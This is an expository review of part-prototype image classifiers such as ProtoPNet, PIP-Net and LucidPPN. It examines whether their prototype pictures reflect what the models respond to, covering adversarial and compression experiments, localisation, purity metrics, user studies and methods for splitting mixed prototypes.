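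In a very large codebook, learned vectors can be nearly the same as training examples. The bird dataset has 5,994 training photographs, which give about 294,000 patches on a 7-by-7 grid. The largest codebook that Janusz and colleagues tried has 128,000 vectors, almost one for every two patches, so many of the vectors could end up close to individual patches. Accuracy was 87.44 percent at this size and 87.67 percent with 4,000 vectors, so accuracy is no reason to prefer near-copies of patches to summaries of larger groups.

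Part purity allows a rough comparison between learned vectors and projected prototypes. ProtoPNet's prototypes are exact encodings of real patches, and their average part purity on training images is 44 percent. ProtoQuant's learned vectors reach 47 percent. The models differ in other ways, but there is no sign here that being a real example makes a prototype purer.

Purity also depends heavily on the rest of the model. PIP-Net's 92 percent purity comes from a version with a finer 28-by-28 grid of patches. When Janusz and colleagues retrained it with a 7-by-7 grid and let only the last stage of the encoder adapt, purity dropped to 35 percent. Smaller patches contain fewer body parts, which may explain some of the difference.

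To illustrate the most important codebook vectors for a photograph of a daisy, Janusz and colleagues show the training patches nearest to each vector. The patches shown for a single vector come from several classes, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the classes share a visual concept. They may well be right, but a vector that conflated several concepts could produce the same patches.

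## Can the picture of a prototype be trusted?

When the picture of a prototype is a piece of a training photograph, a viewer knows that the encoder turned that piece into a vector at or near the prototype. People usually also expect the prototype to match other patches that look like the picture, and not to match patches that look different. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) states this expectation as an equivalence, in which ProtoPNet should rate two patches as similar exactly when a person does. The paper reports two experiments, each designed to challenge one half of the equivalence.

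### Patches that match but look different

Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on bird photographs, each with a different encoder. They started with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype with a sensible match, such as a head matched to a head. They then searched for a change to the pixels that would lower the prototype's score at the head and raise it somewhere unrelated, such as the stomach. They limited the change to each colour value to 8 on a scale of 255, which is too little for a person to notice. The model still classified the bird correctly, but the head prototype now matched the stomach, with an even higher score than it originally had at the head.

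To measure how often this works, they tested the search on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. It succeeded on 99.5 percent of the photographs with one encoder and 93.0 percent with another. These rates are generous because moving just one of the five prototypes counted as success.

The experiment shows that a patch can be close to a prototype without looking anything like its picture. It is not evidence that head prototypes respond to stomachs in ordinary photographs, because the search for these changes needs full access to the model and they don't arise by accident. An analyst who counted the inputs nearest to each prototype would not find heads and stomachs mixed.

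Training on deliberately altered photographs reduced the success rates to 34.0 and 27.0 percent. But accuracy on normal photographs also fell, from 75.8 to 56.3 percent with the first encoder and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent with the second.

### Patches that look alike but don't match

The other experiment used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files but leaves small blemishes. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and compressed all their training photographs to 20 percent quality. After training, they compared test photographs of those species with compressed copies. A person can barely tell the two versions apart, but the prototypes that matched the compressed version best often had much lower scores on the original. Different prototypes scored highest on the original, so the scores hadn't simply shrunk in proportion.

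| Encoder | Accuracy after ordinary training | Half the species compressed, in training and testing | Same model, original test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75% | 80.19% | 44.75% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58% | 82.14% | 46.12% |
| VGG-19 | 76.39% | 81.08% | 49.60% |

Photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both test sets, so the entire drop comes from the species whose photographs the researchers had compressed. Those species make up about half of the test set, which means accuracy on them fell by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

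The models trained on partly compressed data were also more accurate than the ordinary ones when the test photographs had the same blemishes, probably because the blemishes narrow the choice to half the species. The models had learned a useful clue, but a viewer could not tell this from the prototype pictures, which show heads and wings.

This experiment matters more in practice because the problem can arise without an attacker. Photographs from different sources often differ in lighting, equipment or file format. Hoffmann and colleagues are most concerned about medical images, where a viewer is less likely to notice that something is wrong. When they compressed training photographs at random, regardless of species, accuracy was between 74.6 and 77.7 percent on both test sets. The similarity scores also varied less, though they were still not completely stable.

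Cropping or rotating a photograph can change the matches too. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) rotated a photograph of a western grebe by 25 degrees, and one of ProtoPNet's three closest prototypes was then a piece of background from a photograph of another species. ProtoTree sends each image down a decision tree that tests for one prototype at every branching point, and the same edits did not change the photograph's path. The paper shows this for a single photograph, so it is unclear how often it happens.

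Later work has made some narrower progress. Schlinge and colleagues mention a method that can prove how robust a nearest-prototype classifier is to small changes in its input. But such proofs normally concern the predicted class, which never changed in the head-and-stomach experiment. Elhadri and colleagues still consider the gap between the models' similarity scores and people's judgements of similarity unresolved.

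### Why the highlighted region can mislead

ProtoPNet displays a match as a box on the photograph, based on a 7-by-7 grid of similarity scores. A program enlarges the grid to 224 by 224 pixels, fills in smooth values between the scores, and draws a box around the highest 5 percent. If those values form a single square, it is about 50 pixels wide. The heat map contains only 49 measurements, although it looks as if the model had rated all 50,176 pixels.

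The box is inaccurate because, in a typical encoder, each grid position depends on more than the pixels beneath it. The set of all pixels that can affect a position is its receptive field. The encoder computes each position from a 3-by-3 neighbourhood in the layer below, so after two layers the receptive field is already 5 by 5 pixels. The encoder also halves the grid several times. Once the grid has shrunk to 7 by 7, neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, so one more 3-by-3 layer widens the receptive field by 64 pixels.

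Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, calculated receptive fields for the encoders in earlier part-prototype models. In most of them, every position depends on the whole photograph. The lowest average was about 70 percent of the photograph, for VGG-19. Some of those pixels may have very little influence, but the box doesn't show which ones.

The grid doesn't even have to line up with the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues note that swapping the grid's rows and columns would destroy this alignment. ProtoPNet's predictions would stay the same, because the model uses only each prototype's highest score, wherever in the grid it occurs. But the box for a match at the top right would appear at the bottom left.

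A large receptive field could also explain an odd result from Sinhamahapatra and colleagues. They trained ProtoPNet on computer-generated scenes in which each class had its own combination of three shapes, such as a cube, a sphere and a cone. All the prototypes for one class showed background, yet the model was highly accurate. These prototypes may have encoded information about shapes elsewhere in the scene.

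Part purity has the same weakness, because it depends on which body part lies in the displayed patch. If ten patches all show a head, the prototype is pure by this measure, even if its score also depends on the wings or the branch.

### Models with smaller receptive fields

Carmichael and colleagues' own model, PixPNet, uses an encoder that stops at an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller. It also replaces the enlarged grid with a map based on the exact receptive fields. Each pixel gets the highest similarity score of any grid position that depends on it.

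To compare the two kinds of map, they started with an image of random noise and restored the pixels of the real photograph one at a time, beginning with those that the map rated highest. The fewer pixels it took to recover the prototype's original score, the better the map had identified the pixels that mattered. These are the results for four versions of PixPNet:

| Encoder | Average receptive field | Accuracy on birds | Pixels needed, enlarged grid | Pixels needed, receptive-field map |
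|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, shortened | 9.7% | 75.3% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| VGG-19, shortened | 22.8% | 77.1% | 99.9% | 21.4% |
| VGG-16 | 52.5% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 32.0% |
| VGG-19 | 70.4% | 80.1% | 92.9% | 43.4% |

The enlarged grid did badly even in models with small receptive fields, so much of the problem comes from the display. The choice of map also changes how consistent the prototypes appear. Carmichael and colleagues counted the prototypes that landed on the same labelled body part in at least 80 percent of photographs. For the shortened VGG-13 model, 66.9 percent of prototypes did so with the new map and 48.1 percent with the old one, although the model and its prototypes were the same.

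Accuracy falls as the receptive field shrinks. The most accurate PixPNet reached 81.8 percent, but its receptive field covers, on average, 100 percent of the photograph. By the researchers' own argument, its prototypes therefore depend on the whole photograph, although they list it among the models that localise to parts. A receptive-field map also shows only which pixels could have affected the match, not whether the colour or the shape inside that region mattered.

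### Changing the pixels outside the box

It is also possible to keep the usual encoder and measure how much the surroundings matter. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, take the highest-scoring prototype for each test photograph and draw a box around the top 10 percent of its heat map. They then search for changes outside the box that lower the prototype's score as much as possible. If the score depended only on the pixels in the box, these changes would have no effect. They use four measures, each taken over the whole test set:

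- Activation change is the share of the score that is lost: (score before − score after) / score before.
- Rank change is the increase in the number of prototypes from wrong classes that score higher than the chosen prototype.
- Location change is 1 minus the area that the old and new boxes share, divided by the total area they cover.
- Accuracy change is the drop in the model's accuracy, in percentage points.

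Suppose a prototype's score falls from 4.0 to 3.0 after the change, and one prototype from another species now scores 3.6. The activation change is 25 percent and the rank change is 1. If a 50-by-50-pixel box has moved 25 pixels to the side, the location change is 1 − 1,250/3,750, or 67 percent.

Sacha and colleagues tested ProtoPNet, ProtoPool, ProtoTree and TesNet, a model that compares directions instead of distances. ProtoPNet was the most sensitive to changes outside the box on every measure except location change, and TesNet was the least sensitive overall. In one illustrated case, a prototype lost 75 percent of its score although nothing inside the box had changed. Janusz and colleagues compared ProtoPNet and ProtoQuant in 2026 and reported more recent values for accuracy change.

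Activation change is hard to compare between models with different similarity formulas. If a patch and a prototype are both vectors of length 1 and their squared distance grows from 0.01 to 0.02, ProtoPNet's score falls from 4.61 to 3.93, a loss of 15 percent. A score based on direction falls from 0.995 to 0.990, a loss of 0.5 percent. TesNet's advantage on this measure could therefore come partly from its formula. ProtoPNet also came last on rank change, which doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

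All four measures describe a worst case, since the search looks for the most damaging changes it can find. They don't show how much a prototype's score would vary if the same bird sat on a different branch.

Sacha and colleagues also tried to make the models less sensitive. During training, they ran each photograph through the model twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and penalised any difference between the two similarity maps. They also covered random parts of the training photographs. This improved all four models, ProtoPNet the most, but the second run made training take about 40 percent longer. A model trained this way should respond mainly to the pixels in the highlighted region, although a prototype could still respond to two different concepts that appear there.

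### A bird classifier with pictures of cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced every prototype in a trained bird classifier with a piece of a car photograph. The classifier, ProtoViT, was a part-prototype model whose encoder is a transformer, a network in which every patch can draw on information from the whole image. They chose car patches whose encodings were close to the existing bird prototypes, then retrained the read-out.

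The best version still identified 85.7 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2 percent before the change. A version with a different encoder fell from 86.1 to 83.6 percent, and the smallest version fell from 84.5 to 77.8 percent. The explanations look absurd. In one, the strongest evidence for a least auklet is that the bird's eye matches a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

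The classifier can do this because its encoder has already learned to separate bird species, and the prototypes only have to serve as reference points. On a flat map, the distances to any three points that aren't in a straight line determine a location, whatever is at those points. The analogy is loose because ProtoViT compares directions rather than distances and keeps only the best matches, but 2,000 reference points still provide the read-out with a lot of information.

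The result is strong evidence that high accuracy and high similarity scores are not enough to show that the pictures make sense. It also supports Hoffmann and colleagues' point about latent similarity, since a car patch can lie near a bird prototype in latent space.

Baniecki and Biecek's experiment is much weaker evidence about ordinarily trained models, because they changed the prototypes on purpose. Projection normally takes each prototype from a photograph of the right species. The experiment doesn't show that a normal head prototype responds to something other than heads. Their conclusion that prototype networks are inherently uninterpretable goes further than this experiment can support.

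Some of the car patches share a visible feature with the birds. One prototype matches orange parts of birds to orange parts of cars, and another matches black wings to black car doors. These prototypes might respond to colour, which would be hard to tell from bird pictures alone. Baniecki and Biecek warn that this is also a guess, and that people tend to find a resemblance once they expect one. Looking at more pictures can't settle the question. A better test would be to change the colour in a bird photograph and measure the score again.

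They also found that someone who tampers with a model can keep the tampering from showing in its explanations. They altered PIP-Nets that classify skin lesions and bone X-rays so that adding a small mark to an image changed the diagnosis. In one version, the highlighted prototypes stayed almost the same when the mark was present. Across their experiments, the mark worked about 85 percent of the time. PIP-Net is supposed to abstain when an image contains none of its prototypes, but these models treated about 65 percent of bird photographs as familiar medical images.

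### Do people read the pictures correctly?

Even if a picture reflects what the model responds to, people may draw the wrong conclusions from it. In the largest test, *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 people each to compare ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that explain predictions through heat maps. They used bird species and hid the species names to stop participants from relying on what they already knew.

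In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct species. For the prototype models, this task used only photographs that the model had classified correctly.

| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct predictions | 73.2% | 66.0% |
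| Accepted incorrect predictions | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct species out of four | 54.5% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, so the explanations would help little in practice. If a model is right 80 percent of the time and people accept its predictions at the rates in the table, roughly 85 percent of the predictions they accept from ProtoPNet would be right, and roughly 81 percent of those from ProtoTree. If they accepted every prediction, 80 percent would be right.

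Random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time in the distinction task, so ProtoPNet's explanations did contain useful information. GradCAM, a heat-map method, did better, at 71.2 percent. But when the model had misclassified the photograph, only 26.4 percent of participants' choices with GradCAM were correct. Kim and colleagues didn't run that condition for the prototype models.

They also asked people to rate how similar each prototype was to the patch it matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, or almost zero. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, neither statistically significant. The reported p-values are consistent with correlations calculated from only ten pairs of numbers. With so few pairs, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily produce a measured one of −0.25, so the evidence that people and the model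 judge similarity differently is much stronger for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE relies on fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which are unreliable, and wrongly assumes that each piece of an explanation is understandable by itself. It also objects that participants saw the prototypes sorted by class and without their similarity scores, although many of these models use the scores to reach a decision. This last objection matters because someone who sees ten matches but no scores can't add up the evidence as ProtoPNet does. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues left out most technical details to avoid overwhelming people. For the same reason, they asked participants to make only the last two decisions in ProtoTree, which can involve up to ten. Their results therefore apply to simplified explanations,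 though the full ones might well have been harder to use.

### Coherent pictures and predictable models

In a smaller study, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues showed 15 people prototypes from ten everyday classes, such as snowmobiles, and asked them to guess the class. Participants were right 98 percent of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55 percent with ProtoTree's, which don't belong to particular classes. But when participants judged how useful each prototype was for identifying its class, only 27 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 percent of ProtoTree's got full marks.

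The 98 percent figure measures whether the pictures look coherent. ProtoPNet takes each prototype from a photograph of the right class, so a person can recognise a snowmobile in the picture regardless of whether the model responds to its skis, the snow or a compression blemish. The models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on partly compressed photographs could do well on such a test, even though their accuracy depended heavily on compression, which the pictures don't reveal.

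Agreement between viewers has the same limitation. Michalski and colleagues measured whether people saw the same concepts in a prototype's patches, but not whether the model's scores depended on those concepts.

HIVE's distinction task comes closer to testing whether people can predict what a model does. The prototype models had classified the photographs in this task correctly, so anyone who picked the right species also picked the model's answer. The ProtoConcepts user study asked people directly for the model's choice, and Peng and colleagues asked people which encoder would suit a new task.

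In all three studies, people judged predictions or models that were already fixed. A more demanding test would show them a prototype and ask how its score would change if the bird's wing were blue instead of red. Researchers could then check the answers by running the model on an edited photograph. This is feasible because Nauta and colleagues already make such edits to measure what a prototype responds to, and LucidPPN, a later model, separates colour from other features by design. Someone who had mistaken a colour prototype for a wing prototype would give the wrong answer, even if the prototype's pictures looked coherent.

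## How can a mixed prototype be found and split?

Editing photographs can show what one prototype responds to, but a bird classifier may have hundreds of prototypes. Researchers therefore tend to start with automatic scores that compare each prototype's matches with labelled body parts. They can then repair the prototypes that score badly, or change the training so that fewer prototypes mix concepts.

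### Part purity, pattern purity and consistency

The standard bird dataset marks the centres of 15 body parts. To compute part purity, Nauta and colleagues take the ten photographs in which a prototype scores highest, cut out a 32-by-32-pixel patch around each match, and check which of the marked centres each patch contains. Part purity is the share of the ten patches that contain the part that appears most often.

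Michalski and colleagues use a stricter score for computer-generated birds, which combine 26 known parts into 50 classes. They call each different combination of parts that appears in the ten strongest patches a pattern. If there are k patterns, the pattern purity is 1/k.

Consistency covers the whole test set instead of ten patches. Schlinge and colleagues adapted it from an earlier score. They draw a box around the region a prototype highlights in each photograph, count how often each body part lies inside the box, turn the counts into percentages and average them.

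Suppose six of a prototype's ten strongest patches show only a head, two show a head and a wing, and two show only a wing. Across 1,000 test photographs, the box contains a head in 500, a wing in 400 and a tail in 300.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Part purity | A head in 8 of 10 patches | 80% |
| Pattern purity | Three patterns, so 1/3 | 33% |
| Consistency | (50% + 40% + 30%)/3 | 40% |

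The tail affects only consistency, because it never appears among the ten strongest patches.

Rare exceptions can sharply lower both pattern purity and consistency. If nine patches show a head and the tenth shows a head and a wing, pattern purity is 50 percent, the same as for an even split between the two patterns. If a box contains a head in all 1,000 photographs and a tail in only one, consistency is (100% + 0.1%)/2, or about 50 percent. This calculation assumes that each percentage is a share of the photographs and leaves out parts that never appear. The description by Schlinge and colleagues also fits percentages that add up to 100. The average would then be 1 divided by the number of parts, and a single tail would still halve the score. An analyst therefore can't tell from a low consistency score whether a prototype mixes concepts all the time or almost never.

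### What the scores miss

Part purity excludes weaker matches. If a prototype matches 300 heads with a score of 0.9 and 200 wings with a score of 0.8, its ten strongest patches are all heads, so its part purity is 100 percent.

Nauta and colleagues partly addressed this on PartImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 158 classes with outlined parts. They included every patch where a prototype scored above 0.5, and average purity was still 92 percent. However, a patch only had to overlap a part to count as showing that part. A large part, such as an animal's body, overlaps many patches, so this test is more lenient than the one on birds.

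The scores also depend on which properties have labels. A prototype for "anything bright blue" would get a low part purity even though it represents one concept. Nauta and colleagues suggest that such prototypes, and ones for concepts such as human skin and tree leaves, may partly explain why purity varies so much between prototypes. Conversely, a prototype that matches both red heads and striped heads gets a perfect score because every patch contains a head.

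Some evidence suggests that this second error matters in practice. The ten bird prototypes that the algorithm of Michalski and colleagues ranked as most inconsistent had an average part purity of 84 percent, and most would count as good by that measure. Yet people judged such prototypes inconsistent 91.7 percent of the time. One published example mixes throats and heads of different colours.

Part purity may not reveal a mixed prototype if its concepts always occur together. A bird's eye and the base of its beak are so close that the centres of both may lie in the same patch. Purity is then 100 percent whether the prototype responds to the eye, to the beak, or to the eye on some birds and the beak on others. More photographs won't help if they all contain both parts. An analyst would have to remove one part from the image and measure the prototype's score again.

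All three scores also assume that the match depends on the pixels in the displayed region, which localisation tests often contradict.

### Three networks under similar conditions

In 2025, Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same encoder, ResNet-50, and the same 7-by-7 grid. They trained each model four times on different splits of the data. These are the averages for birds:

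| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes active per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPNet after pruning | 69.1% | 1,892 | 1,262 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

A prototype counts as active if its score is more than a tenth of the highest score in the image.

Consistency was low for all the models, though slightly better for PIP-Net. The highlighted region covered about a tenth of the bird on average, so the prototypes focused on parts, but the part often changed between photographs. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that a prototype can look coherent in one image but correspond to several concepts across the test set. For photographs of animals with labelled attributes, they could hardly guess concepts such as a zebra's stripes from the displays.

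ProtoPNet's automatic pruning of background prototypes didn't help much either, because the pruned model overlapped the background about as much as the original did.

PIP-Net's low consistency contrasts with the high part purity reported in its original paper. Schlinge and colleagues point out that part purity covers only the ten nearest training images. Their coarser grid probably also contributes to the difference. All three models were less accurate than in their original papers, and Schlinge and colleagues describe their own training conditions as suboptimal. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the models behave without careful tuning than of the best they can do.

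### How PIP-Net learns its prototypes

PIP-Net compares patches with altered copies of themselves, which is meant to prevent mixing. Its encoder produces a grid with one number per prototype at each position. A softmax then converts the numbers at each position into each prototype's share of that patch. PIP-Net can have up to 2,048 prototypes with a ResNet-50 encoder and up to 768 with the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny.

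At first, training uses no class labels. The program makes two altered views of each photograph, with changes small enough that a person would still consider the views similar. The alignment loss then checks whether corresponding patches go to the same prototype. It multiplies the two lists of probabilities entry by entry, adds up the products, takes the negative logarithm of the sum, and averages the result over all positions. With only two prototypes, some possible results for one patch are:

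| Probabilities in view 1 | Probabilities in view 2 | Sum of products | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.18 | 1.71 |

The third row has a fairly high loss even though the views agree perfectly. The loss is zero only if both views assign the patch entirely to one prototype.

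A model could also reach zero by assigning every patch in every photograph to the same prototype. Nauta and colleagues prevent this with a second term, the tanh loss. For each prototype, it adds up the highest score from each image in a batch, applies tanh, which levels off at 1, and takes the negative logarithm. A total of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6, a total of 1 gives 0.27, and a total of 3 gives almost zero. Each prototype therefore has to appear somewhere in the batch, but a common one, such as sky, can appear far more often than others.

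After ten epochs, training adds the class labels and a read-out. For each prototype, the model takes the highest probability anywhere in the image and multiplies it by a weight for each class. It then adds up the products for each class. No weight can be negative, so a prototype can't count against a class.

The read-out also has to be sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero. In an example from Nauta and colleagues, three classes have totals of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1. An ordinary softmax gives the second class a probability of 98.3 percent, and removing the weights behind the other totals can barely raise it. During training, PIP-Net replaces each total t with log(t² + 1), which lowers the probability to about 85 percent, so removing weights that support the wrong classes makes more difference. In the finished bird models, more than 99 percent of the weights are zero. The ConvNeXt version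 keeps about 495 prototypes, and a typical prediction relies on only four of them for the chosen class.

These are the part purities on test photographs:

| Model | Encoder | Average part purity | Standard deviation between prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 14% | 16 points |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 36% | 21 points |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet | 43% | 22 points |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 46% | 22 points |
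| PIP-Net | ResNet | 65% | 25 points |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 93% | 15 points |

The fairest comparison is between the ResNet versions, where PIP-Net leads ProtoPNet by 19 points. Switching PIP-Net's encoder to ConvNeXt adds another 28 points, which means that a large part of its best score comes from the encoder rather than the new losses. Nauta and colleagues suspect that ConvNeXt helps because it divides the image into patches at the start.

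The alignment loss makes mixing less likely but doesn't prevent it. The loss compares each patch only with its own copy, so in the "sun or dog" task it never requires a sun to match a dog. This removes the pressure, found in models like ProtoPNet, to match different images of the same class. But the alignment loss is still zero if every sun and every dog is assigned entirely to prototype 5 in both views. The tanh loss encourages the model to use its other prototypes, but it doesn't determine which patches are assigned to them.

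### Splitting a prototype by hand

Michalski and colleagues start with a trained PIP-Net and repair individual prototypes. Their method, YoursProtoP, finds separate groups among a prototype's strongest patches. It connects two patches if their encodings point in similar enough directions, then finds cliques, which are groups in which every patch is connected to every other. A prototype becomes a candidate if its two largest separate cliques contain at least two patches each.

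The program ranks the candidates by dissimilarity, which is 1 minus the similarity of the most similar pair of patches with one patch in each clique. Suppose a prototype matches several heads and several wings, and the most similar head and wing have a similarity of 0.3. Its dissimilarity is then 0.7, so it ranks ahead of a prototype with a dissimilarity of 0.2. The program chooses the threshold for connecting patches by trying a range of values and keeping the one that gives the highest total dissimilarity across all prototypes.

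Once a user has sorted the patches of a highly ranked prototype into concept A, concept B or "something else", the program splits the prototype:

1. It copies the part of the network that computes the prototype's score, along with the prototype's weights in the read-out. At this point the two prototypes behave identically.
2. It freezes the rest of the network and trains the original to respond to the A patches and the copy to respond to the B patches. Because the softmax probabilities sum to one, raising one prototype's score on a patch tends to lower the other's.
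3. It also trains both on patches that strongly match other prototypes, with a penalty if either score rises above about 0.1. Without this step, the two prototypes could start to respond to unrelated patches.
4. It gives the two prototypes new read-out weights and trains those weights for one epoch.

On bird photographs, splitting the ten highest-ranked prototypes raised their average part purity from 84 to 90 percent, while the model's accuracy stayed at 84.3 percent. The program used its own cliques as concepts A and B, so the gain doesn't measure what users achieved. The gain also applies only to the selected prototypes. In a model with about 495 prototypes and an average purity of 92 percent, raising ten of them by six percentage points would raise the overall average by only about a tenth of a point. Michalski and colleagues list the 90 percent alongside whole-model averages for ProtoPNet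 and other networks, which makes the scores look more comparable than they are.

The user study tested splits based on people's own labels. Participants rated 88.3 percent of the new bird prototypes, 84.2 percent of the new car prototypes and 80.4 percent of the new pet prototypes as more consistent than before. These ratings may be slightly inflated, because participants could see from the question which set of pictures came from their own sorting. A comparison with prototypes split at random would have shown how much this affected the ratings.

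Sorting the ten bird prototypes took about six minutes and 120 decisions. At that rate, a person would need about five hours to sort 495 prototypes, so the automatic ranking saves a lot of work. Users' labels agreed with the program's cliques 92 percent of the time for birds and 54 percent for pets. The lower agreement for pets suggests that a fully automatic split would often differ from what a person wants.

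On the computer-generated birds, pattern purity rose most during the first few splits, and accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. A prototype that stands for three concepts needs more than one round of splitting, because each round separates only two concepts.

A deeper limitation is that YoursProtoP freezes the encoder, so it can separate only concepts that the encoder already distinguishes. It couldn't split a "sun or dog" prototype if the encoder gives both objects the same vector.

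### Separating colour from shape

A user can sort patches by what they show, but can't tell from a single patch of a red head whether its colour or its shape matters. In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that measures colour and shape separately.

One branch receives a greyscale copy of the photograph and can use only shape, texture and brightness. The other receives a colour copy shrunk to the size of the encoder's grid and processes each pixel on its own, so it can detect which colours occur where but not the shapes they form. Each branch produces a score between 0 and 1 for every prototype at every position, and the model multiplies the two scores. A patch that scores 0.9 for the shape of a cardinal's head but 0.1 for its colour gets a combined score of 0.09.

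For each prototype, the model keeps the highest product in the image, then averages over the prototypes of a class. In a published example, four prototypes of the lazuli bunting get these scores:

| Shape and texture | Colour | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The average is 0.86, which is the score for the species.

Pach and colleagues also wanted the first prototype of every class to show the same body part, the second to show another, and so on. They used PDiscoNet, a separate network that divides objects into parts without part labels, and trained each prototype to respond in the region of its assigned part. This makes it easy to compare the heads or wings of two species.

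To test how much the models rely on colour, they shifted the hues in bird photographs while keeping the brightness the same:

| Model | Original photographs | Shifted hues |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN, greyscale branch only | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| LucidPPN, both branches | 81.9% | 71.7% |

The greyscale branch couldn't have changed its answers, because its input was the same in both tests. The result for PIP-Net is more informative because it shows how much the model depends on colour, which a viewer who saw one of its head prototypes could easily miss.

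Separating colour from the other visual features lowers accuracy on birds. LucidPPN reached 81.5 percent, while a single-branch version that took colour photographs as input and had the same help from PDiscoNet reached 86.6 percent. On cars the difference was only 0.3 points, and the greyscale branch was as accurate alone as with the colour branch, which makes sense because the same car model comes in many colours.

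In a first user study, 90 people saw explanations for a model's two most likely species and guessed which one it had chosen. They were right 67.9 percent of the time with LucidPPN, 60.0 percent with PIP-Net, and 69.9 percent with the single-branch version. Pach and colleagues accept that most of the improvement comes from matching prototypes to body parts, so this study gives no evidence that separating colour helped.

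In a second study, forty people rated how much colour had influenced a decision by LucidPPN, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers counted colour as important if the full model was right and the greyscale branch alone was wrong. People who saw the separate scores judged correctly 60.9 percent of the time. Those who saw the same kind of pictures without scores were right 49.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The pictures included greyscale patches and a bar of typical colours to separate colour from shape, but they weren't enough without the scores.

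LucidPPN mainly makes the pictures less ambiguous. It doesn't guarantee that each prototype stands for one concept, because its colour branch could learn to score both red and blue highly for the same prototype, and its greyscale branch still combines shape with texture.

### Forcing prototypes apart

Other designs are meant to stop prototypes from duplicating each other. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes all the prototypes before training and trains only the encoder. The prototypes are orthonormal, so each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. Each class normally gets five, so a model for 200 bird species has 1,000 prototypes in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

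As in PIP-Net, the model applies a softmax across the prototypes at each patch and keeps each prototype's highest score in the image. It then scales the vector of scores to unit length and compares it with a fixed target, or anchor, for each class, which has equal values for that class's prototypes and zeros for all others.

Suppose there are two classes with two prototypes each, and the anchor of the first class is (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). An image that matches only the first prototype has the list (1, 0, 0, 0), and its similarity to the anchor is 0.71. An image that matches the first two equally has the list (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and its similarity is 1. The model therefore does better if it finds evidence for every prototype of the correct class instead of relying on one.

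OPAL needs only the ordinary classification loss and one stage of training. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny encoder, it reached 85.6 percent accuracy on birds, compared with 84.2 percent for the encoder alone. Carretero and colleagues report that removing the competition between prototypes lowered accuracy to 82.0 percent and increased duplication. In their comparison of consistency on birds, OPAL came second among the prototype models.

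Designers can also let the prototypes move during training while keeping them perpendicular. The prototypes can then adapt to the data, whereas in OPAL only the encoder adapts. After each training step, a program can return the prototypes to the Stiefel manifold, which is the set of all ordered lists of a given number of perpendicular unit vectors. In two dimensions, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) could rotate together to (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). TesNet uses a related idea, a Grassmann manifold, whose points are subspaces instead of lists of vectors. But a 128-dimensional space can contain at most 128 perpendicular vectors, so a model like ProtoPNet couldn't make all 2,000 of its prototypes perpendicular without a much larger latent space.

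Another option is to give each prototype its own attention head, a component that assigns a weight to every patch and combines the patches using those weights. One head can then give the most weight to the beak and another to the tail. This separates the parts of an image that the prototypes draw on, without requiring their vectors to be perpendicular.

None of these methods ensures that each prototype stands for a single concept. Diversity is a relation between prototypes, while mixing concerns the inputs that one prototype responds to, so all four combinations are possible:

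| Prototype 1 responds to | Prototype 2 responds to | Are they different? | Is each one pure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Wings | Yes | Yes |
| Heads and wings | Tails and feet | Yes | No |
| Heads | Heads | No | Yes |
| Heads and wings | Heads and wings | No | No |

In the second row, the encoder could map heads and wings to (1, 0), and tails and feet to (0, 1). The prototypes would be exactly perpendicular, yet each would mix two parts. In OPAL, the prototypes are perpendicular before the model is trained on any photographs, so their angles can't be evidence of what they later represent. Attention heads could also mix parts across images, if an attention head attended to the beak in one photograph and the tail in the next.

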